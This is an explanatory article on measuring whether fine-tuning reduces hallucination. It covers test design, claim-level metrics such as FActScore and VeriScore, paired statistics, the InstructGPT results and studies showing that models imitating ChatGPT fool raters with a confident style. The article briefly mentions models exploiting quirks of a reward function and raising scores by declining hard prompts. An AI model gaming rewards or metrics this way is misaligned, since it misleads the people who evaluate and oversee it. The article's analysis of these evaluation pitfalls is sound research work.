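# Does fine-tuning reduce hallucination? Comparing a model's factual answers before and after, and why fluent answers mislead the comparison

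## How a before-and-after comparison works and what it counts

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its first, general training on text. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. To find out whether it also makes the answers more accurate, researchers ask the model the same factual questions before and after fine-tuning and score both sets of answers. Fine-tuning tends to change the length and layout of an answer along with its content, so the result depends a good deal on what the scorer counts.

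*Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on fact-checking, describes hallucination as plausible-sounding text that is factually wrong. Here, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The definition includes unsupported statements because a checker often finds no evidence for or against a statement. Most of the questions are closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or a search engine. If a model says the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born in Lyon, that is a hallucination, because he was born in Paris. If it says it does not know, that is a refusal, and how to score refusals is a separate problem.

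### From base model to tuned model

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. This training does not reward accuracy as such. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* with the example of Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace. A model that always replied "idk, probably Paris?" would be right nearly every time, yet training would penalise it severely because the answer is phrased differently in the text it has to predict. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including wrong ones, is penalised less because it gives at least some probability to whatever the text contains.

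Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this kind of training on example prompts, each paired with an answer to imitate. The model learns the style of those answers and possibly some of their content.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With too much training, the model exploits quirks of the reward function, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from their starting values.

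Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Developers can train a reward function on these pairs and then apply reinforcement learning, or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward function. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against the model's probabilities before the tuning. The result depends largely on why the people who labelled the pairs preferred one answer to the other. If they liked tidy answers, the training pushes toward tidiness, and accuracy improves only to the extent that tidier answers are also more accurate.

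A chat model in public use has often gone through several of these stages, so a comparison needs to define "before". The starting model is the model as it was just before the round of tuning being tested, whether it was a base model or had already been tuned. The tuned model is the result of that round.

### Running the comparison

Researchers first choose a set of test prompts and keep them out of the tuning data. Tian and colleagues, who tuned models to write more accurate biographies, took 355 well-known people and reserved 59 for the test. Splitting the data by person matters because two biographies of the same person share most of their facts, so a model tuned on one has in effect seen the answers to the other.

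Nobody can guarantee by design that a large public collection of tuning data excludes the test questions, so someone has to search for overlaps. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports an audit of about six million examples from 309 source tasks. It treats practice on similar tasks as legitimate and the presence of the test questions themselves as leakage. The paper also describes how the developers of Tulu 3, an openly documented tuning recipe, exclude any training dataset that overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. Their software looks for identical text, shared runs of words and passages that are close in meaning. Without such a check, a higher score may only mean that the model memorised the test.

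Both models then answer under the same decoding settings. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and decoding is the process of choosing from them. The main setting, temperature, controls how often the model outputs something other than the most likely option. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after nearly thirty rounds of training and set the temperature at 0.6 throughout. If they had run the starting models at a high temperature and the tuned ones at zero, part of any difference would have come from the setting.

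Because decoding involves chance, the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from using one sample of questions rather than another. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Lowering the temperature also makes answers more consistent, but it can shift the average score, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against using it to reduce prediction noise.

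Wang applies this to HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and only the overall averages compared, two models of middling accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Comparing them problem by problem lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The figures for factual questions will differ, but many comparisons use a few hundred questions or fewer, so a gain of three or four points from single answers is weak evidence of improvement.

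Graders, whether people or language models, should not be told which model wrote which answer, and they should see the two answers in random order. A change in style may still reveal which model was tuned, and it can sway graders even if they can't tell which model wrote an answer. Graders therefore also need to check the answers against an outside source, such as a list of reference answers, Wikipedia or search results. The researchers choose this source in advance and use it for both sets of answers.

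### A fair "before" model

Base models are difficult to score because they continue text and have not been trained to answer questions. Harmon and colleagues found that base models sometimes finish a question and then write the next one, so they stopped the decoding once an answer had appeared. A model with extra training on computer code could answer a question about a US president and then continue with code that contained further answers. A scorer who marked such output wrong would mistake a failure to follow the format for a lack of knowledge.

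The usual remedy is to put a few example questions and answers in the prompt, so that the model is likely to continue with another answer. Harmon and colleagues gave base models such examples solely to teach the format. This makes a comparison possible, though perhaps not an even one. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that the base model sees only a handful of relevant examples in its prompt, while the instruction-tuned model has trained on a great many, including examples of closely related tasks. The study therefore looks mainly at how closely the two models' scores correlate, and treats a direct comparison of their performance as unfair.

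With suitable prompting, the base model sometimes does better. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked for the areas of 100 places using unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is". They sampled 8 to 12 answers for each place and kept the most common one. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, got 88 right. The instruction-tuned version got 59 right through its chat interface and 58 with the same unfinished sentences, so different prompts do not explain the gap. At least one sampled answer was correct for 95 places with the base model and for 69 with the tuned one. The gap was much smaller in the older Gemma 2 27B, where the base version got 72 right and the tuned version 64.

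Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. A dozen samples per question don't quite establish that, since an answer may have become rare rather than disappeared. They also chose each model's best wording on the same 100 places they scored, which they acknowledge makes the numbers somewhat too high. Still, it is hard to attribute a thirty-point gap to these problems alone, and a tester who had asked the base model plain questions might have missed it.

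The other remedy is to replace the base model with a lightly tuned one. Tian and colleagues compare their accuracy-tuned models with an SFT model that already writes biographies in the right form, so the models differ only in the preference tuning they wanted to test. This comparison answers a narrower question, because it would not reveal whether the SFT stage had itself made the model less accurate.

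A related proposal, train-before-test, gives every model the same small amount of tuning before any comparison, so that none has an advantage from prior practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that the method is sensitive to the choice of tuning data, at least for reasoning tasks. Suitable data also may not exist. For example, the training data that comes with MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, mostly exercises reading comprehension.

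### Scoring short answers

For a question with a short answer, the simplest score is exact match, which counts an answer as right if it equals the reference after trivial clean-up, such as ignoring capital letters. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Exact match wrongly rejects "NE Patriots" when the reference has "New England Patriots", an example from *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026). Scorers therefore add lists of acceptable aliases, allow a margin for numbers (Khalil and Mourad accepted an area within 5% of the reference), or use an automatic judge to check whether two answers mean the same thing.

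The rule for matching answers matters more in a before-and-after comparison than in a ranking of finished products. If tuning changes a model's usual answer from "Paris" to "Yo-Yo Ma comes from Paris, France," a strict exact match marks the new answer wrong, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

Word-overlap measures have the opposite weakness. They give partial credit for resembling a reference text, and as Rahman and colleagues note, a text can score high on them and still be factually wrong. For example, a biography in which only the birth year is wrong shares nearly all its words with the correct version.

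### Scoring long answers

A biography or an explanation is rarely right or wrong as a whole, so scorers break it into claims, each a single checkable statement. Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that a source supports, and coverage is the number of correct claims in the answer.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, built the method that much later work relies on. They prompt a model with "Tell me a bio of" and a person's name, and set refusals aside. A language model splits each biography into what they call atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each. For every such claim the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a second language model, with the passages in view, judges the claim true or false. The score of one answer is

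precision = supported claims / all claims

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it did not refuse. The splitting is worth the trouble because sentences are too coarse a unit: in ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. When people did the checking, at about $4 per biography, ChatGPT scored 58% and its predecessor InstructGPT 42%.

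The automatic version comes close to those human scores, but the size of its error depends on the kind of text it checks. One variant missed the human score by 0.4 points for ChatGPT, but the same variant missed it by 9.9 points for Perplexity AI, which writes its answers from search results. A before-and-after comparison subtracts one estimate from another, so if tuning changes the writing in a way that affects the checker, the difference will include the resulting error. Checking a sample of claims from both models by hand helps guard against this.

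Precision also doesn't measure coverage. Alpaca and Vicuna are two early chat models that different groups tuned from the same base model, LLaMA. Their 7-billion-parameter versions both reached a FActScore of around 40%, but Alpaca produced about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. That is roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims for Alpaca, against 18 and 27 for Vicuna. FActScore also weights every claim equally, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong middle initial. And because refusals are excluded, a model can raise its score by declining to write the harder biographies. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

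Tuning can also lower a model's precision just by making it write more, without changing its knowledge. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography are less accurate than those near the beginning, probably because models start with the best-known facts and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, tried to repair two of these faults. Their method extracts only verifiable claims. It passes over advice, opinions and comparisons, such as a remark that a plant pigment is like a superhero cape, which earlier methods would have tried to fact-check. It then looks up each claim with Google Search and has a language model decide whether the results support it. To bring coverage in, the method combines precision with a measure of recall. If an answer contains C claims, of which S have support, then

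P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

K is the number of supported claims a response needs for full marks on recall. For each type of question, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot prompts. The final VeriScore is the average F1@K over the prompts.

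F1@K favours longer answers, as they acknowledge. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5, one writing about 16 sentences per answer and the other about 9. The version with longer answers averaged 56.0 and the other 43.5, a gap they attribute to recall. As long as S is below K, the formula reduces to 2S / (C + K), and adding one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model scoring 0.6 therefore gains, on average, from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right. Someone testing whether tuning reduced hallucination may not want to reward such guesses.

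Papers disagree about K. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that a single constant per dataset does not reflect how many claims a good answer should contain, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) keeps the combined score, with GPT-5 as the checker, but describes K as the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues used the median number of all extracted claims. A lower K makes full recall easier to reach, so VeriScores from different papers may not be comparable.

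VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against the search results, which supported 55% of them, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. The inconclusive claims were often too general to pin down or linked two things that no single search result mentioned together. Treating the unsupported share as the rate of false claims would therefore overstate how many are false. Fine-tuning that moves a model from plain dates toward broader explanations could also raise the unsupported share without adding any false claims.

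### An invented example: ten novels in a neat list

Suppose a researcher asks both the starting model and the tuned model to list an author's novels. The starting model names three, all real. The tuned model gives a short introduction and a numbered list of ten, of which six are real and four do not exist.

| Invented example | Starting model | Tuned model | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
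| Correct items | 3 | 6 | Tuned |
| Wrong items | 0 | 4 | Starting |
| Precision | 100% | 60% | Starting |

Someone who counts correct items will report that tuning doubled the model's usable knowledge, while someone who counts wrong items or measures precision will report that it introduced hallucination where there had been none. F1@K doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on K. Both models score exactly 0.75 when K is 5, but the starting model scores higher when K is 4 (0.86 to 0.75), and the tuned model scores higher when K is 6 (0.75 to 0.67). The right measure depends on how the answers will be used. A librarian who will look up every title may prefer the longer list, but a student who will copy it into an essay is better off with the starting model's three titles. Reporting correct and wrong items separately lets both of them judge.

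The neat format doesn't raise any of these numbers, and real models do show gaps this large between formatting and content. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked 34 models 9,045 questions with list answers and scored format and facts separately. On the simpler questions, Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, formatted the list correctly 76% of the time but scored 5 out of 100 for content. GPT-5.4 formatted it correctly 85% of the time and scored 44.5 for content. Their program pairs each item with its counterpart in the reference list before a judge sees it, because a judge shown a whole list tends to accept it when most of the items look plausible.

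### An invented example: 200 questions, asked twice

The other invented case uses short questions, each simply right or wrong. There are 200 of them, and both models answer every one.

| Invented example | Right after tuning | Wrong after tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before tuning | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong before tuning | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 80 out of 200 to 90 out of 200, or from 40% to 45%. To judge whether such a rise could be luck, statisticians use McNemar's test, which suits before-and-after data because it keeps each question paired with itself. The 130 questions whose result stayed the same carry no information about the direction of change, so the test sets them aside. If tuning made no difference on balance, the other 70 should split about evenly between gains and losses. The test statistic is the squared difference between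 gains and losses, divided by their sum:

(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 100 / 70 = 1.43

This gives a p-value of about 0.23 (chi-squared distribution, one degree of freedom), meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly a quarter of the time. A rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 13.

The number of answers that changed between right and wrong matters as much as the net gain. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) discusses a medical study of 161 patients in which the number in complete remission rose from 65 to 75 after a treatment, also a net gain of ten. Only 22 patients had changed, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse, so the statistic is 4.55 and the p-value is 0.033. For small samples, Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p variant of the test. They advise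 against two common alternatives, the exact conditional test and the version with a continuity correction, because these tests too often miss real differences.

McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same obscure politician are not independent, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives formulas for paired comparisons with such clusters of related questions. If the researchers sampled several answers per question, each question's score is the fraction of answers that were correct, and they can average the before-and-after differences in these scores instead of using McNemar's test.

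Thirty of the answers in the table went from right to wrong, more than a third of everything the starting model got right. The accuracy figures don't show this loss. Harmon and colleagues argue that an average is the wrong summary for knowledge because facts are not interchangeable, so knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They sort every question into the same four cells and report gains and losses separately. In the invented example, 15% of questions went from right to wrong. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a comparable share, between 6% and 16% on average, in models whose overall scores had improved, though it tested reasoning problems and not questions of fact.

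Some of the thirty may be noise. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two runs with no tuning in between will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time. On multiple-choice tests, Harmon and colleagues subtract the number of such flips that guessing would produce. On open questions, a researcher can run the starting model twice and count how many answers change. Harmon and colleagues caution that even a loss that remains after this check may not mean the fact is gone from the model, since a different prompt might still bring it out.

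## Models trained to imitate ChatGPT: high ratings, fewer correct answers

In early 2022, OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, made up information about half as often as the base model. A year later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley fine-tuned smaller open models on conversations with ChatGPT. Readers often rated these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's, but the models answered fewer factual questions correctly than before the tuning. The two groups measured different things, and both results need careful reading.

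### InstructGPT and the halved hallucination rate

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that contractors had written, then reinforcement learning with a reward function trained on the contractors' rankings of several outputs per prompt.

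Contractors read the models' outputs for prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted and answered yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it contained a hallucination. They found hallucinations in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. These figures cover only closed-domain tasks, in which the prompt supplies the facts, such as summarising an article or answering a question about a passage. In these tasks, a hallucination is information in the output that the prompt does not contain.

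This is a different test from recall. Suppose a customer pastes in an article about Yo-Yo Ma that never mentions his birthplace. A summary that adds that he was born in Paris counts as a hallucination, although the statement is true. If another customer asks where he was born and the model answers Lyon, that false answer is not counted. The halved rate is good evidence that InstructGPT kept closer to the supplied text, but little evidence of how accurately it recalled what it learned in training. Summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction tasks also made up less than 9% of the prompts in the dataset of rankings, while open questions, which the model has to answer from its own knowledge, made up 12%.

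The result also depends on which model counts as "before". OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents InstructGPT as an improvement on GPT-3, but its chart also includes the SFT model. With all model sizes combined, the hallucination rates were 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (The paper's figure for InstructGPT is 21%.) Tuning therefore cut GPT-3's hallucination rate by more than half overall, but the second stage more than doubled the SFT model's rate, even though the contractors preferred the final model's outputs.

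One possible reason is that the contractors who ranked the outputs were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness. OpenAI reversed that order only for the final evaluation, so the reward function was trained on rankings in which a helpful answer could rank higher despite an invented detail. Another possible reason is length, since a one-line summary has little room for invention. On a separate test of offensive language, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the SFT model was the least toxic and the least preferred, and suggested that it might be writing very short or degenerate responses. Counting the claims in each output would have helped to separate these explanations.

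The paper's other measure of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, comes closer to testing recall. It has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When OpenAI described the new test, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and people on 94%. A response counts as truthful if it says nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualifies. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also counted the responses that were both truthful and informative.

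By automatic scoring, the largest GPT-3 did this on 25% of the questions, the SFT model on 27% and InstructGPT on 69%. The gains were smaller when people graded the answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe them as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. In their acknowledgements, they thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

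In some cases, most of a model's truthful answers were uninformative. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the largest SFT model answered 85% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its responses were also informative. A good score on TruthfulQA mainly shows that a model avoids popular myths, which it can do without knowing any more about, say, who played a minor part in a television series.

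OpenAI's post describes the tuning as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since this used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. OpenAI did not claim to have taught GPT-3 new facts. The post's description does not settle what happens when developers tune a model on answers from a different model that knows more.

### Tuning on ChatGPT's answers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups tried to match it cheaply by collecting its answers and fine-tuning an open model, usually Meta's LLaMA, to imitate them. The developers of Vicuna, one of these models, estimated that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitation models to test such claims.

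The researchers made two training sets. The larger one, ShareGPT-Mix, contains about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The smaller one imitates Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, such as what the bird in *The Lion King* is called. To make it, the researchers showed ChatGPT a few real question-answer pairs at a time and asked for similar ones, with answers of a few words, until they had 6,000. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two newer LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

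The researchers hired 71 crowd workers to judge the models trained on conversations, using 255 prompts kept out of the training data. Each worker saw a prompt with two unlabelled answers in random order, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and chose the better answer by "overall subjective quality" or called it a tie. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. With 255 prompts, the sampling error on that figure is about six percentage points either way.

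The researchers also ran Natural Questions on the models before and after the tuning and scored the answers by exact match:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short question-answer pairs | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the conversations left both models further below that score than they started, and the smaller model lost about two fifths of its own score. Training on the short question-answer pairs, which were far fewer, closed more than half of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT.

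The other tests in the study covered general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). Training on conversations did not improve scores on either test, and adding more conversations did not help. Starting from a larger LLaMA model did raise the scores. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, and that a set of conversations perhaps a thousand times smaller than the initial training data can't supply the knowledge it lacks.

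### A confident list about reinforcement learning

The paper illustrates the problem with a technical question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program by reward, for example to play a game. With REINFORCE, the program plays a game to the end, then makes the moves it chose more likely in proportion to the total reward. Learning is noisy because an excellent move gets no credit if the program later loses through bad luck.

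Actor-critic methods add a second component, the critic, which learns to predict how much reward to expect from a given position. The actor, which chooses moves, learns from whether things went better or worse than the critic predicted. This removes much of the noise and lets the program learn before the game ends.

ChatGPT's answer mentions both the added critic and the reduction in noise, and Gudibande and colleagues rate it mostly correct. The answer from their best imitation model looks much the same, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary that begins with "Overall". The list has four items:

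- Actor-critic methods supposedly use a single critic, whereas REINFORCE uses a separate one for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic at all, and adding one is the main difference between the two.
- They supposedly use a single actor, whereas REINFORCE has a separate one for each action. But REINFORCE also learns one policy, meaning one rule for choosing among all the available actions.
- They supposedly learn the policy and the actor together, whereas REINFORCE learns them separately. The actor is the policy, so this difference cannot exist.
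- They supposedly choose actions using an optimistic estimate of value, whereas REINFORCE uses the critic's estimate. This again gives REINFORCE a critic it does not have. The critic in an actor-critic method is not meant to be optimistic either, and its usual job is to guide the actor's training, not to pick the moves.

Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, which is a little harsh because its first sentence correctly describes actor-critic methods as combining a policy with an estimate of value. That sentence also equates the actor with the policy, so an attentive reader could notice that the third item contradicts it. Catching the other errors takes some knowledge of the subject, since the model uses the right terms in sentences that sound plausible. A crowd worker without that knowledge can judge the two answers by little except their layout and tone, which are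 nearly identical.

### Measuring the imitation of style

To measure how closely the models had copied ChatGPT's style, the researchers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT's answers vary, so they also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The similarity between those two gives a rough upper limit on how close an imitation can come.

| Measure | LLaMA | Tuned on 20M tokens | Tuned on 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
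|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The model had matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone by the time it had trained on 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After 150 million, it used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT.

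Gudibande and colleagues argue that the raters were so favourable because the answers were confident and well organised, and people without expertise or much time missed the errors. The timing partly fits this explanation, since the ratings and the authoritative tone both levelled off quickly as the training data grew. The use of lists kept rising from 50% to 81% without a matching rise in the ratings, so lists alone probably don't explain them. But larger imitation models received higher ratings and also did better on the knowledge tests, so the raters were evidently responding to some real differences in quality.

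Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem. When it ranked the same kind of answer pairs, it preferred ChatGPT's answers somewhat more often than the crowd workers did. Like theirs, its ratings stayed roughly flat as the amount of imitation data increased and rose with the size of the model. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may share some human biases, a possibility that later experiments tested by changing style and accuracy separately.

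### How far the results support the conclusion

The ratings and the factual scores come from different prompts. Nobody checked the facts in the 255 pairs of answers shown to raters, so we don't know how many errors the raters missed. Many of those answers may have contained few checkable facts. When the researchers classified 50 user queries from ShareGPT, only 16% were general questions, while 31% were requests to write something. If the test prompts had a similar mix, a rater could reasonably prefer the imitation model's poem or email even though the model answered factual questions less accurately than ChatGPT. The actor-critic answer is only one example of a polished answer that was wrong, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

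The 70% figure also includes ties, so it is not the share of prompts on which people preferred the imitation model. A crowd worker who could not tell which of two explanations was correct had good reason to rate them equal, and when most workers rated a pair equal, the result counted in the imitation model's favour.

The raters compared the tuned models with ChatGPT, not directly with LLaMA. The paper's charts show the untuned LLaMA 13B on the same scale, which allows an indirect comparison, and the researchers report that the untuned models often failed to follow instructions. People would therefore probably have preferred the tuned models to LLaMA. But a direct comparison on factual prompts, with the facts checked, would have answered the question much better.

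The fall in the Natural Questions scores is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned from ChatGPT to reply in full sentences can lose points under exact match even when its answer is correct. The improvement from the short question-answer pairs is also hard to interpret, because those pairs taught the model to reply in a few words, which the scoring rewards. Format alone would therefore move both scores in the directions shown in the table.

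*Llama 2* (2023) reports that the untuned Falcon 7B scored 15.7 on Natural Questions with no examples in the prompt and 24.0 with 64 examples. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that GPT-3 rose from 14.6 to 29.9 with the same change. Neither model was tuned between the two tests, so a change of prompt alone can cause a larger difference than the seven points between 17 and 10.

InstructGPT is an even closer parallel, because Ouyang and colleagues tested the model before and after tuning, both with and without examples in the prompt. On DROP, a test of reasoning about a passage, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples and InstructGPT scored 15.2. With four example passages in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and InstructGPT scored 33.3, so most of the apparent loss disappeared once the prompt showed what an answer should look like.

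It therefore matters how many examples Gudibande and colleagues put in each prompt, and their paper is inconsistent about this. They describe the experiment as 3-shot, meaning three examples per prompt, but the caption of the table with the Natural Questions scores is labelled zero-shot, meaning none. Three examples would have given the tuned models some guidance on format, making the fall in their scores harder to dismiss, whereas with none, much of the fall could come from full-sentence answers. The charts in the 2024 version are labelled 3-shot, which favours the first reading but doesn't settle which setting produced the table. The starting scores look reasonable, since *GPT-Fathom* (2023) lists 17.6 and 20.8 for the same two LLaMA models with one example.

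Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They attribute the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests, and leave open whether a different training method could prevent them. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes more generally that conventional tests and metrics do not capture all the abilities that open-ended conversation requires.

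However, answer format is unlikely to explain the whole drop on Natural Questions. The imitation models' scores also did not improve on MMLU, where the questions are multiple-choice and the prompt contained five examples. Khalil and Mourad's test of place areas, which used a much newer model, found a large gap between the base and tuned versions that different prompts did not explain. Some of the lost points on Natural Questions may reflect facts that the tuned LLaMA models could no longer produce reliably. Manually checking the answers that exact match rejected would show how many of the lost points do.

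Even if format caused the whole fall, the high ratings would still be a misleading measure of knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues found no sign that training LLaMA on around 100,000 of ChatGPT's answers had brought it closer to ChatGPT on any broad test of knowledge or skill. Someone who relied on the 70% figure would have expected the two models to be nearly equal. The evidence that the ratings are misleading is considerably stronger than the evidence that the tuning made LLaMA forget facts.

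### Later work on learning from a stronger model

In the 2024 conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande and colleagues are less critical of imitation. They added tests of school mathematics and summarisation, and now describe imitation as useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output. They still find that more imitation data does not close the gap in ability.

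*FLAME*, a 2024 study by Lin, Gao and colleagues of how to make tuning more factual, found that even supervised fine-tuning on more factual responses did not always produce a more factual model. It also found that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often increases the number of false claims a model makes, and traced part of the increase to training on information the model did not already know.

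In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) examined a simpler form of learning from a stronger model. They had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B answer questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. If a model's answer contained a correct answer from the reference list, they kept the correct answer as training data, and otherwise they replaced it with "I don't know". This produced one training set based on what the 7B model knew and another on what the 13B model knew. They tuned a copy of the 7B model on each set and tested both copies on 17,524 new questions.

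They repeated the comparison for five lengths of training, from one pass through the data to five. Averaged over all five, the results were:

| Response on the test | Tuned on the 7B model's answers | Tuned on the 13B model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| Wrong | 704 | 1,491 |
| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |

Wee and Baghdadi report that learning from the larger model increased wrong answers by an average of 125% and correct answers by 11%. These percentages make the result look worse than it was, because the model started with far fewer wrong answers than correct ones. It gave about 787 more correct answers and 787 more wrong ones, because it attempted roughly 1,570 questions that it would otherwise have declined.

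Unlike the ChatGPT conversations, the training answers here had all passed a check against the reference list, so false training data is an unlikely cause. Wee and Baghdadi argue that the 7B model learned to guess because it was trained to answer questions whose answers it did not know. A simpler explanation also fits their data. The 13B model knew more, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which may simply have taught the 7B model to decline less often. A researcher could test this by giving both training sets the same proportion of "I don't know" responses. The study also leaves out the untuned 7B model, so it cannot show whether either of the two ways of tuning it compares reduced hallucination.

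## Experiments on how style misleads human raters and automatic judges

Gudibande and colleagues could not show that confident, tidy writing had hidden the imitation models' mistakes from raters. A direct test needs a separate count of errors and answers that differ in style but are roughly equal in accuracy, or differ in accuracy but are roughly alike in style. Two experiments from 2023 come close. A third, from 2024, compared how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. Other researchers have run similar tests on automatic judges, the language models that now do much of the rating.

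### Cautious and assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, including factual errors, and were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

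| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

For baseline answers, the crowd reported factual errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. That fraction was less than a tenth for assertive answers and more than half for cautious ones. Compared with the baseline, the crowd reported more factual errors in the cautious answers, while the researchers reported fewer.

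However, the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% of answers to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the figures above, so the remaining cautious answers may come from easier prompts. Those answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. Either difference could explain why the researchers found fewer errors, so this does not mean that a cautious tone makes a model more accurate.

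Neither difference explains why the crowd found more errors. Tone might, but the cautious answers were also worse in other ways. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model offered to explain ordinary gin instead. In a separate check, the researchers showed workers some answers to a different prompt. The workers marked these as less factual, although the mismatch had no bearing on whether the statements were true. A bad overall impression had evidently affected their judgement of the facts, and the same may have happened with the cautious answers.

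The researchers also checked only about 60 answers per instruction before setting aside refusals, and their percentages work out at roughly 12, 6 and 14 faulty answers. Differences this small between the three tones could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers is much too large to be chance, though part of it comes from the method. Four workers marked each answer and the majority decided, so an error that only one of them noticed did not count.

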